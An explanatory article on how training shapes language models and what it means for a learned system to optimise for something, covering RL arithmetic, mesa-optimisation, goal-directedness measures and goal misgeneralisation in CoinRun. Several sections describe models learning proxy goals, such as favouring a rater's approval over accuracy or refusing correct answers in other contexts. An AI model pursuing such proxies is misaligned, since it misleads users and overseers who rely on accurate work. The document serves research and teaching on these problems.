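# Whether AI systems optimise for quality, and what optimisation means for learned systems

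## How training works, and what "quality" could mean

In machine learning, optimisation means adjusting a system little by little to raise or lower some number. Engineers optimise a spam filter by altering its settings until it mislabels fewer messages. People also use the word for finished products, as when they say that a news feed "optimises for" engagement, a chatbot for approval, or a writing assistant for quality. These claims are about what a system does once it is running, and they are harder to check than they seem.

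Programmers wrote older chess programs by hand, including the formula that scored each position, so anyone with the source code could see what the program maximised. Nobody writes such a formula into a language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. A training process adjusts the model until its outputs score well. The result is a very long list of numbers, none labelled as a goal, which makes it harder to tell what the model maximises, if anything.

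### Loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers. Its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, determine which output each input produces. Training means changing the parameters.

The smallest possible model has one parameter, w, and multiplies its input by w. If w is 2 and the input is 2, the output is 4. If the right answer is 6, the error is 2. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the error is, and a common choice is the error squared, here 4. Calculus gives the slope, which is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. Near this point, the loss falls by about 8 per unit increase in w. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to the slope. With a step size of 0.05, w moves from 2 to 2.4, the output rises to 4.8 and the loss drops to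 1.44. Further steps bring w close to 3, where the loss is zero.

Language models go through the same procedure on a vastly larger scale. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its model MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active at a time. A language model takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

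Averaged over a large body of text, this number is a useful measure of how well a model predicts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text. Researchers compute it on text kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses figures for 13 OpenAI models, all measured on one fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year.

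The training program computes the loss by comparing the model's predictions with the true next token. When training ends, the developer keeps the parameters. A model answering a question has no true next token to compare its output with, so it computes no loss. A low loss is a fact about how the model was formed, and it doesn't show whether anything inside the model corresponds to "predict well".

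### The stages of training

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the standard order as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning (RL). In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous quantity of writing, which produces a base model that continues documents. Supervised fine-tuning usually keeps the same loss but switches to selected examples, such as requests paired with good replies. Quality enters at this stage only through the choice of examples. The loss measures resemblance to the example, so gradient descent will fit a mediocre reply as closely as an excellent one.

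In RL, the model instead writes its own answers, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training program makes the better-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics, the grader may compare the answer with a known solution. For code, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, it may be a checking function such as a unit test, a small program that runs the code and checks whether it behaves correctly. The grader may also be a person or a reward model, a network that predicts which output people would prefer. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, notes that where no check exists, developers rely heavily on other language models as graders.

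Actual recipes are less tidy than the three-stage picture. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) followed it fairly closely, with human demonstrations, a reward model and then RL against that reward model. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, alternated between RL and supervised stages. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which a developer trains many specialist models, then trains a single student network to learn from all of them. The specialists' rewards affect the finished model only indirectly, which makes it awkward to speak of a single objective that the model was trained on.

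The balance between the stages has changed a great deal. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, still described spending on RL as generally small compared with spending on pretraining. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces the firm's later estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining fell from 67% of their compute to 7%, while post-training (everything after pretraining, including RL) rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

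Individual models show the same shift. By Lambert's count, RL for DeepSeek R1 used about 5% as many GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) as pretraining. For Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026, RL used more than 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released a month later, the ratio was about four, although this depends on a guess at how many chips were used for pretraining. GPU-hours also somewhat overstate RL's share of the computation, since much of the time goes into generating answers, when the chips do less arithmetic per hour. RL's share also varies between pipelines. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that RL used 17% of total compute, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours, in the pipeline it measured, and predicts that the share will grow.

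This shift matters to anyone asking what a model optimises for, because pretraining loss doesn't show which answers the graders later favoured. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from RL. Kourabi and Patel (2026) also credit RL with major gains in capability across the industry.

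### What a reward does to a model

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The grader gives A a reward of 0.5 and B a reward of 1. The average reward is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

The probabilities are calculated from two numbers that textbooks call preferences, or logits, though the term doesn't imply liking anything. The softmax formula raises e to the power of each preference and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. RL adjusts the preferences to raise the average reward, and the first step is to find how much the average would change if one preference rose slightly. Raising A's preference shifts probability from B to A at a rate of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A's reward is 0.5 and B's is 1, so the average changes at a rate of 0.16 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.08. In general, this rate equals the answer's probability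 times the difference between its reward and the average.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.08 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | +0.4 | +0.08 |

A's preference goes down and B's goes up by the same amount. After one update with a step size of 1, the probabilities are about 0.77 for A and 0.23 for B, and the average reward has risen to 0.61. After enough updates, B's probability gets close to 1. A's preference falls even though its reward is positive, because the direction of the change depends on whether an answer's reward is above or below the average.

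A real model has too many possible answers to calculate the average exactly, so the training program estimates it from samples. In one popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek used for R1, the model writes several answers to the same question and the program compares them. In the two-answer case, if the model writes B, the program calculates the parameter change that would make B more likely and multiplies it by 0.4. If the model writes A, the program calculates the change that would make A more likely and multiplies it by −0.1, which reverses its direction. B's preference therefore rises by 0.32 the one time in five that the model writes B, and by 0.02 the other four times, which averages to the 0.08 in the table.

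So the reward is a number in the training program that multiplies an update to the model's parameters. The model need not receive this number, because its input is the question, which can be the same whether the eventual score is 0 or 1. After the update, B is more likely. The network may come to represent the reward, the grader or the fact that scoring took place, but the arithmetic doesn't require it to. Researchers dispute whether trained agents come to treat reward as their goal.

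Because the answer's own probability is a factor in the push, RL has little effect on answers that the model hardly ever gives. If B had started at 0.001, the push on it would have been about 0.0005 instead of 0.08. This partly explains why RL comes last. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fixes the total compute for very small models and varies how much of it goes to each stage. When total compute is low, nearly all of it is best used for pretraining, since a weak starting model limits what RL can achieve. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

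The multiplier also applies to the whole answer, including parts that had nothing to do with the score. This is a serious problem on long tasks. Lambert shows figures from one day of a Microsoft AI training run in which the median attempt at a software-engineering problem took 93 minutes and 249 turns. If a single score arrives at the end, it multiplies the update for every step, whether or not the step was sensible. Only comparison across many attempts can separate the steps that helped from those that made no difference.

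Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) illustrate this effect in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when the question is labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses when the label says B. "Bob" does the reverse. The fine-tuned model opened as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. The researchers then ran RL on 480 prompts, all with label A, and rewarded only correct answers, with no reward for using either name.

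The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A-labelled questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while its accuracy on B-labelled questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions under the two labels were identical. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model became Bob and lost accuracy on A-labelled questions. They built the two characters deliberately, so the result does not show how often anything similar happens in ordinary training. It does show that rewarding correct answers can produce a model that refuses to give them in other contexts, because that refusal was linked to the behaviour that earned the reward.

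### Quality, judgement, score and goal

A pupil asks a chatbot for an essay on why summer is warmer than winter. The chatbot writes a clear, well-organised and confident essay, but wrongly explains that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. The seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, and the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. A rater who does not know this gives the essay the top mark.

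The essay's quality is how well it meets the standard that its users or makers care about. If that standard is a correct explanation, the quality is poor. Users and makers may care about different things, and the pupil might have wanted only something to hand in. The rater judged the essay excellent. The recorded score is a 1 in a database, and it can differ from the rater's judgement. The rater may have had a doubt about the second paragraph that the form had no space for, or a reward model may have predicted the score without anyone reading the essay. The quality, the judgement and the score don't settle what the trained model pursues, if it pursues anything. It might pursue accuracy but hold a mistaken belief, or it might pursue readers' approval. The essay might also come from habits of phrasing with no aim behind them.

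Training uses only the score. Let B in the table above be this false essay, with its reward of 1, and let A be a correct but plodding essay about axial tilt, which the same rater gave 0.5. The calculation is the same as before, and the model becomes more likely to write the false essay. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, and anything it leaves out has no effect on the update.

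How much the score differs from quality depends on the task. In *What is RLVR?*, Kyars defines RL from verifiable rewards by its use of checkable outcomes. The score then doesn't depend on a rater's impressions, because a proof checker, for example, either accepts a proof or rejects it. The score can still differ from quality, since a program may pass its tests and be bad software. Kyars holds that the more verifiable a task is, the more developers can improve models at it, and calls writing "extremely unverifiable". An essay's score is therefore usually somebody's opinion or a prediction of that opinion.

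### Three senses of "optimises for"

The claim that "the AI optimises for quality" is ambiguous. "Quality" may mean actual quality, approval, or the score, and "the AI" may mean the model or the company and its training process. Microsoft AI describes treating model development as "a system-level optimization problem" and building "a hill-climbing machine" to solve it. The optimiser in that description is the organisation, and the description could be accurate even if the models it produces don't optimise for anything.

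The verb "optimise" has three senses. A system is *selected for* X if it came out of a training process that kept whatever scored well on X. This describes the system's history and leaves open what the system itself pursues. A system *steers towards* X if its behaviour keeps bringing X about even when circumstances change. A system *searches for* X if it internally compares possible actions or outputs by how well they achieve X and picks accordingly. Theorists have proposed stricter definitions of optimisation and disagree about which systems qualify, but most everyday claims use one of these three senses.

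Each sense requires different evidence. Training records can establish what a model was selected for. Finding out what it steers towards requires changing the circumstances and observing what it does, and finding out whether it searches generally requires looking inside the network. The Alice model was selected for correct answers to A-labelled questions. It does not steer towards correct answers in general, since it stops giving them when the label is different. The experiment did not test whether it searches.

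The essay-writing model would need a similar test, such as asking it the same question again and mentioning that the reader is an astronomer. If it explains the tilt of the axis to the astronomer but returns to the false account for readers who seem likely to prefer it, its behaviour steers towards the reader's approval. If it explains the tilt to everyone, including readers who would mark it down, it is more likely steering towards accuracy. If it repeats the false account to the astronomer in the same pleasant prose, it may be steering towards neither, and the high rating explains only how the model came to write that way.

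## What counts as an optimiser: a bottle cap, a liver and a feed-ranking program

A screw cap keeps water in a bottle. Without it, much of the water would spill or evaporate. Still, few people would say the cap optimises for keeping water in, since whoever designed it did the optimising.

The AI researcher Daniel Filan used the bottle cap in 2018 as a counterexample to a natural definition of optimisation. Under that definition, a system optimises for a quantity if the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were missing or behaved randomly. His other counterexample was a liver. If the liver failed, its owner could not work and would have less money in the bank. Given how the rest of the body works, the liver could also do little differently to raise the balance. The definition therefore makes the liver an optimiser of its owner's bank balance, although its work is to break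 down toxins, make proteins and help with digestion.

Nobody should trust a definition of optimisation on language models if it fails on bottle caps and livers. *Defining optimization*, an undated page from a research wiki, reports that no formal definition is currently accepted and lists the bottle cap among the hard cases. The main proposals use different criteria: how unlikely the result is, whether the system recovers from interference, what happens inside it, and how well a supposed goal predicts its behaviour.

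### Unlikely outcomes

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) puts a number on optimisation. The first step is to rank all possible outcomes by how much the supposed optimiser would prefer them. The next is to find what share of them are at least as good as the outcome that occurred. Then:

optimisation in bits = log₂(1 ÷ share)

If 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved, the result is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. Each further bit halves that fraction.

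The number of bits depends heavily on which outcomes are considered. An essay that only 1 in 1,024 student essays can match represents 10 bits of optimisation, but even a poor essay would represent thousands when compared with random strings of letters. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, deals with this by assuming a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system did nothing or took some standard action.

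Suppose that water in an open bottle has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving a day in a rucksack. The cap then achieves 10 bits of optimisation, so by that measure alone it is an optimiser. Yudkowsky avoids this conclusion by also requiring that no better description of the system leaves out optimisation. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. Likewise, describing the cap as "a rigid object that fits the neck of the bottle" is enough to predict everything it will do. Filan accepted that this condition excludes the cap, and brought in the liver because no such simple description covers it.

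The condition also partly handles the liver. Yudkowsky requires a supposed goal to make future observations easier to predict, and "maximises the bank balance" is little help in predicting what a liver does. But the definition now depends mostly on prediction, and much less on how improbable the result is. Yudkowsky concedes that the condition depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being from the workings of the brain without mentioning goals. Filan objected to definitions of this kind because they fail for anyone who has a program's source code and can calculate what it will do. The developer of a language model is in roughly that position, since they have every parameter.

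An unlikely outcome can be evidence against an optimiser. One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if any optimiser in the area would be sure to achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there is none.

Yudkowsky also discusses Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did their optimisation once, while the program had to work through every game separately. Similarly, all of the improvement over chance in a language model's essays may come from training, which the developer did once.

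### Recovery from interference

A program can find the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It starts with a guess, x, and uses (x² − 2)² as its loss, which is zero when x² equals 2. With a guess of 1 and a step size of 0.001, the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. After many steps the guess settles at about 1.41421. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next step brings it down to 2.916, and it keeps falling until it reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after that kind of interference.

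*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) builds a definition on this example. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it along the way. A negative guess is outside the square-root program's basin and sends it to −1.41421 instead. A building crew together with its materials and blueprint also qualifies, because the crew will rebuild a wall that someone knocks down overnight. A table of moving billiard balls doesn't qualify, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest.

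The definition applies to the whole system and doesn't require separating the part that optimises from the part it acts on. A tree grows back towards its full height after losing branches, and it may have no such division. A ball in a valley also counts, though only weakly. It rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts, but a small barrier will stop it. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system robust to many more disturbances.

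Flint holds that this definition resolves Filan's cases. If someone pours out half the bottle's water, the cap does nothing to bring it back. The bottle ends up full only if it starts full, so the basin is no wider than the target. A person who earns a living forms an optimising system for money, since after losing one job they look for another. The liver keeps that person alive, but it doesn't change what it does when wages fall. The body is also an optimising system for blood sugar, and the liver does some of the correcting by storing glucose after a meal and releasing it later.

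The definition is hard to apply to programs that solve a problem in one go. To find the x that makes x² − 6x smallest, a program can work out the slope, 2x − 6, set it to zero and solve, which gives 3. It has found an optimum without improving on an earlier guess. The computer still passes through a series of states on the way to the answer, but if someone alters the half-finished algebra, the answer will be wrong, so the system does not recover in the way that Flint requires.

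It is also unclear what makes a target small. Consider a program that sets a variable to 0. If the variable can hold 1,024 different values, then 1,024 starting states lead to one final state. If it can hold four billion, the basin is four million times larger relative to the target, but setting the variable to 0 is no harder. Whether a system passes the test also depends on which target is chosen. A satellite doesn't return to its orbit after a push, so it fails if the orbit is the target. But air resistance will eventually bring it down from any low orbit, so it passes if the target is wreckage on the ground. *Defining optimization* accepts that simple systems like these count as optimisers and treats agents as the more interesting class.

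These objections make it hard to decide whether something is an optimiser in general, but they are less of a problem for narrower claims. Once we name a target and a kind of disturbance, an experiment can establish whether the system steers towards the target despite the disturbance.

### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Under this definition, behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap doesn't search for anything and, as far as anyone knows, neither does a liver. Networks that label images generally don't either, even though training made them very accurate.

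The definition separates two optimisers. The *base optimiser* is the learning algorithm, usually gradient descent, which searches for parameters that do well on the training objective. If the network it produces also carries out a search, that network is a *mesa-optimiser* (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"), and the objective of its search is the mesa-objective. No programmer writes the mesa-objective down, and it only has to produce good results during training.

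Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to walk through mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with either objective could navigate equally well, but the one trying to reach something red would go to the furniture instead of the door. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who sometimes decide not to have children.

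They also define a behavioural objective, which is what a system appears from the outside to be pursuing. Everything has one if the description is loose enough. The bottle cap, for example, perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but this objective doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from a description of the cap.

This definition classifies Filan's examples most naturally, but it is hard to apply. A program that looked up the best reply to every chess position in an enormous table would beat any human player, but it would not count as an optimiser because it only looks up its moves. Researchers have to understand how a program works internally to tell whether it plans or uses such a table. They have found planning inside some game-playing networks. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but acknowledge in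 a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

In 2019 the researcher Abram Demski divided optimisation into *selection* and *control*. A selection process can try many candidates, evaluate them and return the best, as gradient descent does with parameters. A control process, such as a thermostat or a guided missile, acts in the world as events unfold and cannot take its actions back. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees through a cold night without comparing heating plans. A chess engine with no opponent searches through possible moves but controls nothing in the world. Language models can involve both processes. A model that writes token by token is closer to control, since each token becomes part of the text it has to continue. If a developer has it write sixteen answers and keeps the best, the developer has added selection from outside.

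### A program with its objective written down

A feed-ranking program determines which posts appear at the top of a social-media feed. In 2023 Twitter published much of the code for its program, along with the weights it used. For each candidate post, a neural network predicted the probability that the user would react in each of ten ways. The program multiplied each probability by a weight, added up the results and sorted the posts by their totals. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. Negative feedback, such as asking to see fewer posts like this one, had a weight of −74, and reporting the post had a weight of −369.

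Suppose the program has two posts to rank. Post A is a careful explanation of a new tax rule, and post B is a sneering remark about people who don't understand tax. The probabilities in the table are invented, and we leave out the other five reactions because we assume they add nothing to either score.

| Reaction | Weight | Probability for A | Points for A | Probability for B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
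| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.06 | 0.810 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.01 | 0.750 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.001 | −0.074 | 0.01 | −0.740 |
| Total | | | 0.206 | | 0.850 |

Post B ranks first, with about four times post A's score, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and ten times as likely to object to it. This order depends on the weights. If the weight on replies were zero, A would score 0.071 and B 0.040, so A would rank first.

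These weights are now out of date. The code that X, formerly Twitter, released in January 2026 uses a network based on the language model Grok to predict reactions, but it still combines the predictions in a weighted sum.

The ranker is an optimiser in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues use. We can tell this without looking inside a neural network, because programmers wrote the objective and the sorting step. If it puts the best of 1,024 posts at the top, it achieves 10 bits of optimisation as measured by its own formula. It fits Flint's definition less well. Shuffling the posts beforehand doesn't change the final order, but if someone swaps two of them after the sort, they stay swapped until the program next runs. In Demski's terms, the ranker is a selection process.

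The program optimises for the score its formula produces, and the formula has no term for quality. Even "engagement" is a loose description, since the 2023 version valued one reply as much as 27 likes. The program also uses predicted reactions, so if the network wrongly predicts that a dull post will attract many replies, the ranker will put that post first and cannot detect the mistake during the sort. The ranker's formula doesn't imply that the network making the predictions has an objective of its own.

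### Goals that predict behaviour

Language models contain no such written formula, so one response is to judge them by whether assuming they have a goal helps to predict what they do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, with rules that map inputs to outputs, or as an agent, with a function that it tries to maximise. They then work out how probable the observed behaviour is under each kind of description. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

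probability of "agent" = (probability of the behaviour if an agent) ÷ (the same + its probability if a device)

If the behaviour has a probability of 0.03 under the agent descriptions and 0.01 under the device descriptions, the answer is 0.03 ÷ 0.04, or 75%.

A falling stone counts as a device, because Newton's laws directly predict the curve of its path, which a desire to reach the ground would not explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "switch on when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays at a high level even without the program's separate look-ahead search. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. Orseau and colleagues therefore see a strong case for treating it as an agent, even if it merely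 reacts to the board. Hubinger and colleagues would first need to know whether the network carries out a search of its own.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They take a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and ask how well it predicts what the system does. Since real agents make mistakes, they consider every level of competence. For each level they use the most random behaviour that would achieve that average utility, so as to assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and its skill. For a single decision, this gives a softmax formula like the one used in training:

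predicted probability of an action ∝ e^(β × expected utility of the action)

Here β stands for competence. When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is:

MEG = maximum over β of the average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of possible actions)]

With several decisions, the terms for each of them are added together.

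In a simple example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is β = ln 2, or about 0.69, which predicts exactly that split. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess would give ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. A high score therefore means that the result is unlikely to be an accident, whether the mouse reliably gets the cheese or reliably misses it.

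The bottle cap scores zero, because it can do only one thing and the logarithm of 1 is 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate one, its score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the distant one. A liver affects its owner's bank balance only through the owner's health, so it must appear at least as directed towards health as towards money.

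The two scores may still be equal, because in normal life a working liver serves both goals. Separating them requires a change in circumstances. If the owner had an insurance policy that paid a fortune for liver failure, a liver that maximised the bank balance should fail, but the real liver would carry on as before. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this weakness in their measure. It describes how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations observed, so a false goal can score as well as the true one until the situation changes.

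The choice of outcome matters just as much. If the outcome is the system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, much as a bottle cap succeeds in behaving like a bottle cap. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would therefore tell us little. The outcome has to be something the text brings about, such as a reader's rating or a program that runs.

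### Whether the goal is only in the description

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that all these measurements depend on the observer's model, and that none reveals an objective property of the system. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, and the measure can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, all behaviour leads to the supposed goal. Whether the mouse then counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer sets up the model.

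Their more serious objection is that every goal has more specific and more general versions that fit the same behaviour, so somebody has to choose which ones to test. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, food in general, or to stop another mouse from getting it. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty, because different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the networks' raw parameters to a second program, which had to identify each network's task. It did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence against looking inside. They acknowledge that the failure may be due to the kind of program they used, and researchers more often study a network's activations,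 the numbers it computes while processing an input, than its parameters.

The best answer to them is that the observer chooses which descriptions to compare, but the system's behaviour determines which one predicts better. Someone has to propose "this cheese" and "any food" as the mouse's possible goals, but putting bread in the maze will then show which description predicts the mouse better. There is no need to separate two descriptions that make the same predictions in every situation anyone cares about. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. For a claim such as "this model optimises for quality", that includes naming the rival goals the test could rule out.

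### Tests on language models

A low score on a task may mean that a model isn't pursuing the goal, or that it is pursuing the goal and lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as:

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of the model's abilities − random result)

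In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. To find out what the model is capable of, the researchers separately ask it to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder averages 17 cm and the model's own towers average 16.5 cm, the model scores 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

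In March and April 2025 the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times at each block count (three, four and five). The other tasks were dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building those towers despite random interruptions, and a combination of all the tasks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks.

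The clearest failure was in measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Long inputs did not fully explain the problem, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one continuous conversation. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

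These models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies. The method also measures only how well a model pursues the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A model that stops early may therefore be pursuing a different goal quite effectively.

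Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in mazes drawn as text. The model received the whole maze and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. On 7 × 7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were among the best available, compared with 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the model steers towards the goal square rather than following a learned habit such as moving right.

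Arghal and colleagues also added a key to the maze. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt didn't always override this association.

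They also tried to judge the model's moves against its own representation of the maze, which bears directly on the complaint that goals exist only in the observer's description. They trained a small network to reconstruct from the model's activations where the model represented the walls, the goal and itself. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, an average of 57.9% were correct on the map, which suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

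The result still depends on an observer, because the researchers chose the categories "wall", "goal" and "agent" that the small network had to find. The map was also blurred, and the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than they fitted the map. With only four possible moves, some of the mistakes would match the map by luck. When the researchers altered the activations to shift the goal or the agent, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. So it is still uncertain whether the model uses the information they read from a single layer to choose its moves.

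## Game-playing networks: the goals they learn and the planning found inside them

Games make good test cases because researchers know exactly what earned reward in training and can alter the game afterwards to see how the network's behaviour changes. Many game-playing networks are also small enough for researchers to trace part of their internal computation.

### The coin at the end of the level

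In the simple platform game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to jump over lava and dodge monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

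They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

The agent's score can hide the problem. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels. But a crude program that kept moving right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding lava and monsters. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their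 own proprietary fix, which identified both possible goals, had a person choose between them, and raised the share of levels where the agent collected the coin to 71.70%.

In the original training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent pursuing the coin and an agent pursuing the right-hand end earned the same reward. The training program adjusted the agent using only that reward, so more training on the same kind of level could not have corrected it for pursuing the right-hand end instead of the coin.

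Something other than reward therefore had to determine which goal the agent learned. Suppose that early in training an agent runs right with probability 0.3 and heads for the coin with probability 0.1. Both behaviours earn a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4. The push, calculated as for the two essays, is 0.18 for running right and 0.06 for heading for the coin. After one update with a step size of 1, running right is about 3.4 times as likely as heading for the coin, up from 3 times. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that this gap keeps widening in a simplified model where RL only changes how often each of several fixed policies appears. A small initial advantage can therefore determine which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect this advantage to go to goals that are simpler for the network to represent or that give more frequent feedback.

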